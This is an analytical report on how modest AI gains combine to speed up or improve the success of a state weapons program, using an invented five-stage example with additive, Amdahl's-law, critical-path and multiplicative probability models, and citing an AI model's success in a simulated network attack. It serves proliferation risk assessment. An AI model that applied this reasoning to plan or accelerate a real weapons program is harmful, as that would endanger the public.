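# How small AI speedups to a state weapons program combine: additive, multiplicative and weakest-link models

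## State weapons programs and the four kinds of gain

A state weapons program is a government-run effort to develop weapons, with its own expert staff, budget and facilities. It must complete each of several stages, by one route or another, before it has a weapon. Artificial intelligence could help a little at many points, for example by finishing a calculation sooner or letting a team do the same work with fewer people. The total benefit depends on how these small gains combine. They might add up or multiply, or they might count only at the step that holds the program back.

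This analysis assumes that a state has already decided to build a weapon. The US National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) describes attempts to write proliferation risk as an equation with three terms: the probability that a state chooses to pursue weapons along some path, the probability that it succeeds, and the consequences. Gains from AI mainly affect the second term. A model of how they combine can estimate how far and how fast a determined program would get, but not how likely a state is to start one.

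### What a state already has

Much of the work on AI and weapons concerns individuals and small groups. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models lone attackers with six parameters. The first few are used to estimate the number of attackers: how many people have a given education, what share of them have the laboratory skill, and what share would try in a given year. In this model, AI mainly raises the share with the skill. Righetti estimates that if AI raised that share by 10 percentage points among science graduates, and also helped attackers plan, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The pool of capable people would grow from about 89,000 to 981,000.

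A state program is a single actor that has already hired people who know the field, so there is no pool of actors for AI to enlarge. Righetti leaves misuse by states to a separate analysis.

AI mostly offers such specialists speed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) expects them to gain pace, breadth and help with troubleshooting rather than basic competence. States may therefore see a smaller relative improvement than novices do. But the review adds that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and advanced facilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% and an expert team's from 50% to 60%. The novice's chance doubles and the team's rises by only a fifth, but the team gains ten percentage points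 while the novice gains one.

Bajema and Zarka (2025) consulted experts over a year for *Revolution or Evolution?*, through interviews, a survey and a workshop. The experts thought that well-resourced states stood to gain the most, through faster research and more efficient production, while for non-state actors and weaker states AI would mainly lower the barriers to information. This is compatible with the view of Chan and colleagues if Chan and colleagues mean proportional gain and the experts meant absolute gain, which is the natural reading. Neither view is based on measurements of a real program. Bajema and Zarka also say a state might gain less than it hoped, because older methods often work well enough and AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same team. It is reasonable to expect AI to save a state time or effort more than teach it the basics, but this has not yet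 been shown.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the difference between what an actor can do with AI and what the same actor can do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses of the word. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for changes between one model version and the next. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for novices and call the help that experts receive "raising the ceiling". By their definition, a state program would have almost no uplift, however many months AI saved it.

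Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn the idea into a number:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

The comparison group has no AI but keeps web search, documentation and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means that AI made no difference. If someone could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability. A state program could complete many of its tasks without AI, so U stays finite and may not rise far above 1. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a U of 5 as their example. A study large enough to detect a fivefold improvement could easily miss one of 10% or 20%.

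The ratio also depends on what is measured. If a task's chance of success rises from 0.90 to 0.95, U calculated from successes is about 1.06, which looks trivial even though the failure rate has halved. For time and cost, where less is better, a percentage cut is easier to read than a ratio.

The baseline for a state program is the same program, with the same staff, money, facilities and ordinary computing, but without the AI being assessed. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, makes a similar comparison, pairing each scenario with a twin in which the actor also uses AI. An analyst also has to specify which older models, if any, the baseline includes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from an actor who makes little or no use of AI, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as one example a world with only the best models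 of 2023. If a program already uses last year's models, it gains from this year's only the difference between them. An analyst who adds up gains measured from different baselines will count some of the improvement twice.

### Four gains and a chance of success

A gain is an improvement in one quantity, and four quantities matter for a state program: time, cost, scale and concealment. All but scale have close counterparts in older work on nuclear proliferation, where the National Research Council lists the typical attributes as technical difficulty, cost, time and the probability of detection.

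Time is the number of months that a stage or the whole program takes. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011), a method for judging how well future nuclear energy systems would resist misuse, defines proliferation time as the minimum time needed to overcome the barriers to proliferation, meaning the total time the state plans for. Its measure of cost covers both money and staffing. That suits this report because a program can often spend money to save staff time or the reverse, so a gain in cost may show up in either.

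Scale is how much the program produces in a given period, or how many attempts it can run in parallel. The concept comes from a different literature, on cybersecurity risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attempts times the number of actors with AI, divided by the same product at the baseline. For a single state, the number of actors cancels out, leaving the ratio of attempts with AI to attempts at the baseline.

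Concealment needs the most careful definition of the four gains. The Generation IV International Forum measures the cumulative probability of detection along a whole path. That probability can fall because the program has become harder to notice or because it finishes sooner, leaving less time to detect it. A detection rate, the chance per month that a still undetected program is discovered, separates these two effects. A gain in concealment is a cut in that rate, whatever happens to the schedule.

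The program does not control the detection rate alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a contest between technologies that enable proliferation and technologies that improve detection, with AI contributing to both. Whether the detection rate rises or falls depends on which side improves faster, so AI outside the program could raise it even while AI helps the program in every other way.

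Besides these four, each stage has a chance of technical success, which is the probability that it works given that the earlier stages have worked. This chance has no unit and cannot exceed 1. It is separate from detection, since a program can fail undetected or be detected while it is going well.

Combining the five quantities into one score requires a judgement about how much each matters to the program, because there is no natural way to convert months saved into percentage points of success. The National Research Council found that scoring methods of this kind can look as objective as a model while obscuring how much they depend on expert judgement.

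### Three models

In an additive model, the total effect is the sum of the effects at each stage. In a multiplicative model, it is the product of the ratios by which each factor improves. In a weakest-link model, the worst stage determines the result, and gains at other stages have no effect.

Whether modest gains look negligible or large can depend on the model used to combine them, as in Walsh's analysis of a chatbot experiment. OpenAI had asked 100 people to answer questions on five tasks, half of them with a chatbot as well as the internet, and found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. Walsh treated the accuracy scores as the chances of success at five successive steps, drew a score at random for each task, multiplied the five together, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average chance of succeeding at all five steps was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it,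 more than three times as high. A weakest-link model would have used only the scores from the worst of the five tasks.

Walsh rightly calls the exercise notional, because a score for a written answer is not the probability of carrying out the step. If part of the difference between the groups was noise, multiplying the five steps would have magnified that too. Still, the data were unchanged, and the small differences became a large one because of the rule for combining them.

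### The example program

Real figures for testing the models are scarce. States usually pursue weapons in secret, and the National Research Council notes that there have been few cases. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, says the relevant data are often classified, especially data on how states use AI.

The program below is therefore invented. Its five stages, A to E, do not represent any particular weapon or technology, and its numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each stage starts when the previous one has finished. A cost unit is a fixed bundle of money and staff.

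| Stage | Months | Cost units | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.9 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 0.8 |
| C | 24 | 100 | 0.3 |
| D | 12 | 40 | 0.7 |
| E | 6 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Whole program | 60 (sum) | 200 (sum) | 0.121 (product) |

The detection rate is 1% a month throughout. Stage C is the hardest stage on every measure. It takes 24 of the 60 months, accounts for half the cost, and fails more often than it succeeds. In a real program, the slowest stage might well not be the riskiest. Using one stage for both keeps the example simple, but it also makes stage C matter more than a single stage often would.

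Like the program, the two sets of AI gains applied to it are invented. The "broad gains" affect every stage. The "gains outside C" are the same, except that they leave time, cost and the chance of success at stage C unchanged.

| Quantity | Broad gains | Gains outside C |
|---|---|---|
| Time and cost at A, B, D and E | cut by 20% | cut by 20% |
| Time and cost at C | cut by 20% | no change |
| Chance of success at A, B, D and E | multiplied by 1.1 | multiplied by 1.1 |
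| Chance of success at C | multiplied by 1.1 | no change |
| Detection rate | cut by 20% | cut by 20% |

Multiplying by 1.1 raises a chance by a tenth of itself, so 0.50 would become 0.55, not 0.60. Neither set includes a gain in scale, and the program makes one attempt at each stage. The sizes of the gains are meant to be modest, similar to what a well-run organisation might get from a good new tool, and are not estimates of what any AI system can do.

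The second set is included because AI may well not help at the stage where a program most needs it. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift so far is mainly in digital tasks and much less in physical ones. If stage C is largely physical work, a program could improve at nearly every other stage, but stage C would still take two years, cost 100 units and have a 0.3 chance of success.

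## Additive gains in time and cost

Time and cost are the simplest quantities to combine. When each stage of a program starts only after the previous one has finished, the program's length is the sum of the lengths of its stages. Its cost is the sum of their costs, whatever order they run in. A saving at one stage therefore reduces the total by the same amount.

### Savings in a strict sequence

Let a stage's share be the fraction of the program's baseline total that it takes up. If AI cuts each stage by some percentage, the cut for the whole program is

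total cut = sum of (share × cut at that stage)

In the example program, stage C takes 40% of the months, B and D take 20% each, and A and E take 10% each. Cost is less evenly spread, with half at stage C and only 5% at stage A.

| Stage | Months: baseline | Broad gains | Gains outside C | Cost: baseline | Broad gains | Gains outside C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
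| B | 12 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 24 | 19.2 | 24 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| D | 12 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| E | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Whole program | 60 | 48 | 52.8 | 200 | 160 | 180 |

The broad gains cut each of the five stages by 20%, which cuts the whole program by 20%, not 100%. The months saved at each stage add up, but the total percentage saved is a weighted average of the percentages at the stages, so it can never exceed the largest of them. An additive model therefore cannot turn several modest gains into a dramatic one, whereas multiplication did so with Walsh's chatbot scores.

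The gains outside stage C save 7.2 months and 20 cost units, or 12% of the time and 10% of the cost. The percentage is lower for cost because stage C, where nothing improves, accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the time.

In this model, a month saved at stage A takes a month off the total whether or not AI also speeds up stage E, so an analyst can estimate the savings at each stage separately and add them. But two gains at the same stage affect each other. If one tool cuts the 12-month stage B by 20% and a second tool cuts what remains by 20%, the stage falls to 9.6 months and then to 7.68, a cut of 36% rather than 40%. If both tools take over the same work, the second may save nothing.

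The same percentage cut also saves very different amounts of time at different stages. A 20% cut to stage C saves 4.8 months, but AI would have to cut stage A by 80% to save as much.

### Amdahl's law

People who measure AI tools often quote a speedup, such as "twice as fast", instead of a percentage cut. A speedup is the baseline time divided by the new time, so a 20% cut is a speedup of 1.25. A stage that took t months takes t ÷ s months after a speedup of s. For the whole program,

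total speedup = sum of t ÷ sum of (t ÷ s)

Dividing the top and bottom by the baseline total turns months into shares:

total speedup = 1 ÷ sum of (share ÷ speedup)

This is a general form of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. His paper, which used no equations, addressed a dispute over whether to build faster computers by linking many processors together (Amdahl 1967). Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed were for housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that fraction but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. This overhead alone would limit a machine with many processors to about five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

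The textbook version has one part that speeds up and one that does not. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) derives the version above, in which every part has its own speedup, and shows that the overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the parts' speedups, weighted by each part's share of the original time. The harmonic mean is the right average for speeds when total time is what matters.

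The next table applies the formula to the example program, with the same speedup at A, B, D and E and no change at C.

| Speedup outside C | Months outside C | Months at C | Total months | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 36 | 24 | 60 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 28.8 | 24 | 52.8 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 | 42 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 24 | 27.6 | 2.17 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 24 | 24 | 2.5 |

Doubling the speed of every stage except C shortens the program to 42 months. Even unlimited speed at the other four stages would leave the 24 months for C, so improving them cannot make the program more than 2.5 times as fast. Because stage times add, a long stage that remains slow limits the overall speedup. An ordinary average of the speedups would obscure this limit. With a tenfold speedup outside C, the weighted arithmetic average is 6.4, which implies a program of 9.4 months, but stage C alone takes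 24.

Each doubling of speed outside stage C also saves less time than the one before. The first saves 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5. Stage C's share of the total time rises from 40% at the baseline to 57% after the first doubling and 87% after a tenfold speedup.

The ceiling hardly matters for small gains. A speedup of 1.25 outside stage C gives a total speedup of 1.14, close to the ordinary average of 1.15. The effect of a small gain depends mainly on how much of the schedule it covers. A 20% cut at the four easier stages saves 7.2 months, while the same cut at stage C saves only 4.8, because the four stages together take longer than C. Saving time can therefore be worthwhile outside the hardest stage. Even unlimited speed at stage C alone would leave 36 months of other work, for a total speedup of only 1.67.

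The same arithmetic helps in interpreting headline speedups. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on AI in chip design, mentions a software company's report of speedups of up to 50 times in one selected workflow, and cautions that such figures do not measure an equal reduction in the time to deliver a chip. If that workflow took up a fifth of a project's time, for example, a 50-fold speedup would shorten the project by just under 20%.

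The estimate of the maximum speedup is only as reliable as the estimate of how much time AI cannot save. Suppose six of the 24 months at stage C turned out to be desk work that AI could do almost instantly. The minimum time would fall from 24 months to 18, and the maximum speedup would rise from 2.5 to 3.3. An analyst who labels a whole stage "physical" and assumes no gain there may set the maximum speedup too low.

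### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that each finished product needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. AI companies are among the few places where outsiders can check this assumption after a large speedup. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also reports that human code review became a new bottleneck, which it cites as an example of Amdahl's law.

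Kwa (2026), at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code, assuming that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even unlimited coding speed could only double total output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers began to use more code for each unit of other work. Kwa's simplest model allows for this, and output in it rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is nearer 2.5, and it could fall to about 2 or slightly below if AI writes longer code to do the same job. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

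Even a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would not make the company's research 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Kwa combines the two using another analyst's formula and estimates an overall speedup of 1.77. Producing eight times as much code therefore less than doubles the pace of progress, although this formula limits the gain less than a strict bottleneck would.

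A state program is probably closer to Amdahl's assumption than a research company is, because it must complete every stage even if one becomes faster. Within a stage that is mostly research, however, staff might substitute work that has become fast for work that is still slow. To the extent that they can, the 2.5-fold ceiling is too low. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) lets the strength of bottlenecks vary between fields, along with the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them. A general formula with a term for bottleneck strength covers all three models of combination.

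Extra speed can also be used to do more instead of finishing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes using AI agents to take on more routine problems in the same time, and connects this to Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law in parallel computing. A state program that used AI this way would increase its scale without shortening its schedule.

A speedup at one stage can lengthen another. Wang argues, without measurements, that AI agents might generate chip designs faster than engineers and testing tools can check them, which would produce more candidates but fewer accepted changes. An additive model can include this effect as a negative saving. If faster work at stage B sent more material to stage C and made C take 10% longer, the extra 2.4 months would cancel the saving from a 20% cut at B.

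### Tasks that run in parallel

Few large projects run in a strict sequence. Planners usually draw them as a network that records which tasks must finish before others can start. A path is a chain of dependent tasks from the start of the project to the end. The project is finished only when every path is, so

duration = length of the longest path

That longest path is the critical path. A task off this path has slack, meaning it can slip by some amount without delaying the project.

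The US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) illustrates this with the interior of a house. Workers lay the floors in six days. They then install the kitchen and laundry room cabinets at the same time, which takes two days for the kitchen and one for the laundry room. Once both are in, they fit the plumbing fixtures in three days. The path through the kitchen takes 11 days and the path through the laundry room takes 10, so the laundry cabinets have one day of slack.

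Halving the time for the laundry cabinets would not shorten the project. Cutting the kitchen cabinets from two days to one would save a day, but both jobs would then be critical, so speeding up the kitchen work further would save no more time unless the laundry work sped up too. Times add along a single path, but when paths run in parallel, the longest one sets the total.

GAO's *Best Practice 6*, an online chapter of the same guidance, explains that a mundane task such as training can be on the critical path, while a task that managers consider important may not be. The critical path also changes as tasks finish early or late. An AI tool that solved an impressive technical problem in a weapons program could therefore leave the end date unchanged, while a more ordinary tool that shortened staff training could bring it forward.

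Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, use this kind of network to study the opposite problem, how an outside power can delay a program. They found that military planners typically assumed the best targets were the critical tasks with the longest delays. An example with six tasks shows why that can be wrong. Five are critical, and each takes four weeks, with a one-week gap before the next. Interference would delay any one of them by two weeks. The other task, Task 5, takes 12 weeks and has two weeks of slack, and interference would delay it by six weeks.

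A two-week delay to any one critical task delays the project by two weeks. A six-week delay to Task 5, which is noncritical, uses up its two weeks of slack and delays the project by the other four. Task 5 is therefore the better target, even though a delay to it of two weeks or less would not delay the project.

Task 5 takes 12 weeks and runs beside three of the four-week tasks, which take 14 weeks in all, counting the two gaps between them. Task 5 therefore has two weeks of slack, so shortening the three tasks beside it can save at most two weeks. If AI halved each of those tasks, it would remove six weeks of work, but the project would finish only two weeks sooner. A 10% cut to each task would remove 1.2 weeks of work, and the project would finish the full 1.2 weeks sooner.

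Once the slack has gone, a gain at Task 5 also starts to save time. Cutting Task 5 from 12 weeks to 10 would have saved nothing at the start, but it saves two weeks after AI has halved the tasks beside it. Gains on parallel paths can therefore save more time together than the sum of what each would save alone, which never happens in a strict sequence.

Speeding up tasks does not shorten the gaps between them, such as delivery times or waiting periods. If AI made all three tasks beside Task 5 instantaneous, that path would still contain two weeks of waiting.

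Suppose that stage B of the example program could run alongside stage C, with both starting after A and finishing before D. The baseline would fall from 60 months to 48, and B would have 12 months of slack. The gains outside C would bring the program to 43.2 months, a saving of 4.8 months instead of 7.2, because the 2.4 months saved at B would no longer shorten the program. The greatest possible speedup from work outside C would drop from 2.5 to 2. The cost saving would still be 20 units, because a task costs money whether or not it has slack.

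If the plan stays fixed, AI cannot shorten a project by more than the time it saves on the original critical path, because the project still cannot finish until every task on that path is done. An analyst who does not know how a program's tasks depend on one another can therefore use the sum of all the savings as an upper limit on the months gained. This limit no longer holds if the program can change its plan in response to the gains.

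### Buying time with money

One such change is to spend more on a task so that it finishes sooner, which planners call crashing. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, model it simply. Each task has a normal duration, a price for each week of reduction, and a shortest possible duration that no amount of money can reduce. The manager chooses how many weeks to buy at each task, subject to a budget:

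sum of (weeks bought × price per week) ≤ crashing budget

A sensible manager spends the budget on critical tasks, and moves on to others when they become critical.

In practice, the price of saving time may rise as a manager saves more of it. GAO warns that crashing raises costs and may lower quality, especially if the extra workers have less experience. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases the communication burden, roughly with the square of the number of people. Similarly, Amdahl estimated that two computer processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver about 1.8 times the performance.

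The shortest possible duration of a task may also depend on how well an organisation can divide the work. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the means to divide it, coordinate it and combine the results, such as teams of AI agents. So besides shortening a task directly, AI might let a program crash it further than money alone could.

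Crashing lets a program convert a gain in cost into a gain in time. Suppose the example program can shorten stage C for five cost units a month, down to a minimum of 18 months. The gains outside C bring the program to 52.8 months and 180 cost units. If the program spends the 20 units it has saved on crashing stage C, it shortens the stage by four months and finishes in 48.8 months at the original cost of 200. It can choose either result or something in between, but it cannot finish in 48.8 months for 180 units, so an analyst who counts both the 20 units and the four months counts the same gain twice.

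Gains in other stages shorten stage C only through crashing, which cuts it by four months even though AI does not help with the work there. Money saved at an easy stage can be spent on a hard one, so AI may speed up the hard stage even when it offers no technical help there. How much it does so depends on whether the program was short of money. A state that already had all the money it could use would have crashed stage C before AI was available, so savings elsewhere would not shorten it further.

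Analysts can make the same mistake with labour. If a stage needs ten people for 12 months, or 120 person-months, and AI does a fifth of the work, 96 person-months remain. That work could occupy the same ten people for 9.6 months or eight people for 12 months. Either way, the labour cost falls by 20%. An analyst who assumes both the smaller team and the shorter schedule counts only 76.8 person-months, a 36% cut, even though AI did only 20% of the work. The broad gains in the example program fit the first case, in which the same team finishes sooner and so costs less.

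Managers can also save time by overlapping tasks that they would normally do in sequence. GAO calls this fast tracking and warns that it can lower quality and add risk. Some of the months saved this way may come with a lower chance of success. A model of time and cost alone would leave out both this effect and the shorter exposure to detection.

### Alternative technologies

A program may have more than one way to reach an intermediate goal. In the model that Brown and colleagues use, the manager chooses one technology and can then ignore the tasks that belong only to the others. The duration of the program becomes

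duration = the shortest result, over all permitted choices of technology, of the longest path

Speeding up a route that the program would not otherwise choose saves no time until that route becomes the fastest. Suppose the example program could also complete stage C by a second route that takes 30 months instead of 24. A 20% cut would bring the second route level with the first and save nothing. A 30% cut would bring it down to 21 months, so the program would switch routes. It would save only three months, although AI had removed nine months of work from the second route. An assessment of only the route in use would miss this gain.

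Having a choice of routes also limits the damage from a delay. If an outside power delayed the first route by ten months, the program would switch to the second and lose only six. Brown and colleagues therefore let the program respond after seeing the interference, by choosing its technology and deciding which tasks to crash. The outside power looks for the delays that do the most harm after the program's best response.

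An analyst who assumes the program's plan is fixed will tend to underestimate the time that AI saves, because the program can change its plan to take advantage of the gains. The same assumption leads the analyst to overestimate the harm from delays.

Working out the best response to an interdiction plan can be hard. When the technology is fixed and crashing is impossible, the analyst only has to find the longest path, which a computer can do quickly even for a large network. Allowing crashing at a fixed price per week turns the task into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers also solve efficiently. Choosing between technologies is harder. Brown and colleagues proved that finding the fastest combination is in general NP-complete, even without crashing, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a polynomial of the problem's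 size. The analyst faces this difficulty when evaluating even a single interdiction plan, before searching for the best one.

The difficulty comes from the number of combinations. Three independent choices between two technologies give eight combinations to check, while 20 such choices give more than a million. But Brown and colleagues point out that real programs often have only a few serious options. If a program must use one of three technologies, the analyst can solve three simpler scheduling problems and compare the answers. To find the gain from AI, the analyst can work out the schedule for each technology with and without AI, then compare the fastest schedule with AI to the fastest without it.

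## Multiplicative gains in the chance of success

A program that saves 20% of the time at every stage finishes 20% sooner. But the program succeeds only if every stage works, so if each of five stages becomes a tenth more likely to work, the chance that all five work rises by much more than a tenth.

### The chain rule

Of 1,000 hypothetical copies of the example program, 900 get through stage A, 720 through stage B and 216 through stage C, and 121 complete stage E. The broad gains multiply each stage's chance of success by 1.1, which raises the number that finish from 121 to 195.

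| Stage | Chance: baseline | Programs left | Chance: broad gains | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 900 | 0.99 | 990 |
| B | 0.8 | 720 | 0.88 | 871 |
| C | 0.3 | 216 | 0.33 | 287 |
| D | 0.7 | 151 | 0.77 | 221 |
| E | 0.8 | 121 | 0.88 | 195 |

The calculation is an application of the chain rule of probability:

chance of completing all stages = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A to C) × P(E, given A to D)

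Each term covers only the programs that have completed the earlier stages. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same product in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common safety thresholds across AI companies. They point out that the product is exact when the chances are truly conditional. The stages do not have to be independent. If teams that do well at stage B also tend to do well at stage C, the 0.3 at C already reflects that, because it describes only teams that got through B.

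The product is wrong if an analyst instead uses an average team's chance of success at each step. Righetti gives the example of a procedure with 14 hard steps and a 3% chance of error at each, a rate taken from surgery. Multiplying the 14 success rates of 0.97 gives a 65% chance of completing the procedure. Righetti notes that this is probably too low. A surgeon who has completed ten operations without a mistake is likely to be a good surgeon, so their chance of success in the eleventh should be above average.

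It is hard for experts to estimate every term given the whole history before it. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* instead estimated the chance of each step in an attack given only that the previous step had succeeded. This shortcut is safe if each step can succeed only when all the earlier ones have, as in the example program, where stage C cannot begin until A and B are complete. If steps can succeed separately, the shortcut may lose information.

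### How small gains compound

Suppose AI multiplies the chance of success at each stage by some ratio. The baseline chances cancel, and

total ratio = ratio at A × ratio at B × ratio at C × ratio at D × ratio at E

The broad gains multiply the chance of success at each of the five stages by 1.1. This multiplies the program's overall chance by 1.1 to the fifth power, or 1.61, raising it from 0.121 to 0.195. The gains outside C apply to only four stages, so they multiply the overall chance by 1.1 to the fourth power, or 1.46, raising it to 0.177.

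Missing the gain at stage C lowers the program's chance of success exactly as much as missing the same gain at stage A, because multiplication gives every stage equal weight. In the additive model of time, a 20% cut at C saves four times as much time as one at A, because C takes four times as long.

If the five gains of 10% were added, the overall chance of success would rise by 50%, to 0.181. Multiplying them raises it by 61%. The extra 11 percentage points come from stages improving together. Five stages form ten pairs, and each pair contributes 10% of 10%, or one percentage point. Groups of three or more stages contribute the rest. With gains of 2%, each pair contributes only 0.04 of a point, so compounding adds little.

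| Gain at each stage | Five stages, added | Five stages, multiplied | Twenty stages, added | Twenty stages, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 10.4% | 40% | 49% |
| 5% | 25% | 28% | 100% | 165% |
| 10% | 50% | 61% | 200% | 573% |

For a handful of stages and gains of a few per cent, adding and multiplying give nearly the same answer. Even at 10% per stage, the example program ends at 0.181 by adding and 0.195 by multiplying, a difference that would be smaller than the uncertainty in any real estimate. The more important point is that gains in the chance of success accumulate across stages, whereas percentage cuts in time are averaged.

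The result depends a good deal on the number of stages, which the analyst chooses. Splitting each of the five stages in two and assuming a 10% gain at all ten parts would raise the ratio from 1.61 to 2.6, before allowing for parts whose chance of success reaches 100%, even though the program would be the same. When a gain is measured for a whole stage, the gains assigned to its parts must multiply to that figure.

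This makes it less surprising that the average chance of completing five steps more than tripled in Walsh's chatbot calculation. A 3.4-fold increase over five steps is equivalent to a gain of about 28% per step, compounded. The typical underlying score rose from roughly 0.35 to 0.44, which is nine percentage points but more than a quarter of the starting value.

Errors compound in the same way. If an analyst sets all five chances in the example program 10% too low, the total comes out 41% too low. Anterola and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy in their cyber model. They multiplied estimates for the phases of an attack on a company's network, mostly borrowed from an earlier study of ransomware, and got a 0.084 chance that the whole attack would succeed. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had completed an entire simulated attack in six of ten tries, or 0.60. They treat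 the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

Some of that gap probably arises because the simulation gave the model a fixed way into the network, whereas the product includes a 0.6 chance of getting in. Ten tries is also a small sample. Modest errors in the estimates could produce the rest. Seven of the phases had estimates below 1, averaging about 0.70. An average of 0.93 would have given 0.60, so estimates a quarter too low at each of these phases are enough to make the product seven times too low.

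One response is to carry the uncertainty through the calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* fits a distribution to each expert's estimate and multiplies thousands of random samples, which produces a range for the total instead of a single figure. This helps with ordinary uncertainty, but not if the experts all err in the same direction, because the samples will contain the same bias.

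Errors in the baseline chances affect the estimated ratio less than the estimated chance of success. If every baseline chance in the example program is 10% too low, correcting them would raise the totals with and without AI by the same factor and leave the ratio at 1.61, as long as no stage's chance reaches 100%. An analyst can therefore estimate reasonably well how much AI multiplies a program's chance of success while knowing little about the chance itself. Estimating the gain in percentage points, on which the extra risk of a completed weapon depends, requires both the ratio and the baseline chance of success.

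### Headroom

A stage's headroom is how much its chance of success can rise before it reaches 1. Improving a stage with a chance of p can multiply the total chance of success by at most 1 ÷ p, which is 1.11 at stage A and 3.33 at stage C.

The next table improves one stage of the example program at a time and leaves the other four alone. The starting total is 0.121.

| Stage improved | Baseline chance | Total if the chance rises by a tenth | Total if it rises by 5 percentage points | Total if the stage becomes certain |
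|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0.134 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.151 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 0.403 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.151 |

Multiplying a stage's chance of success by a given ratio has the same effect on the program whichever stage it is. Adding a given number of percentage points helps most at the weakest stage, because five points is a sixth of 0.3 but only an eighteenth of 0.9. Perfecting stage C alone would raise the program's chance of success to 0.40, while perfecting the other four stages together would raise it only to 0.30.

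Among the 1,000 imaginary programs, perfecting stage A lets the 100 that used to fail there continue. But 87 of them then fail at a later stage, mostly at C, so only 13 more programs finish.

Whether stage C deserves special attention therefore depends on what kind of improvement AI brings. Multiplying the chance of success by 1.1 means cutting failures from 10% to 1% at stage A, but only from 70% to 67% at stage C. Very few tools would eliminate nine-tenths of the failures at one stage and barely reduce them at another, so the broad gains assume a generous improvement at stage A.

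Suppose instead that a tool halves the failures wherever a program uses it. At stage C, the chance of success would rise from 0.3 to 0.65, and the overall chance would rise to 0.262. Halving the failures at the other four stages but not at C would raise the overall chance only to 0.196. An analyst who reads that a tool "improves success by 10%" needs to know whether that means a ratio, percentage points or a share of the failures, because which stages matter most depends on the meaning.

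Headroom also affects how a product of chances changes as AI improves. Suppose the program receives the broad gains repeatedly, and each round multiplies every chance by 1.1 until that chance reaches 1.

| Rounds of broad gains | Chance of completing all stages | Ratio to the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.121 | |
| 1 | 0.195 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.439 | 1.18 |
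| 5 | 0.483 | 1.10 |

Stage A reaches certainty in the second round, B and E in the third, and D in the fourth. By the fifth round only stage C can still improve, so the program's chance of success equals the chance at C, and the multiplicative model gives the same answer as a weakest-link model. The two can look alike whenever one stage is poor and the rest are close to their limits.

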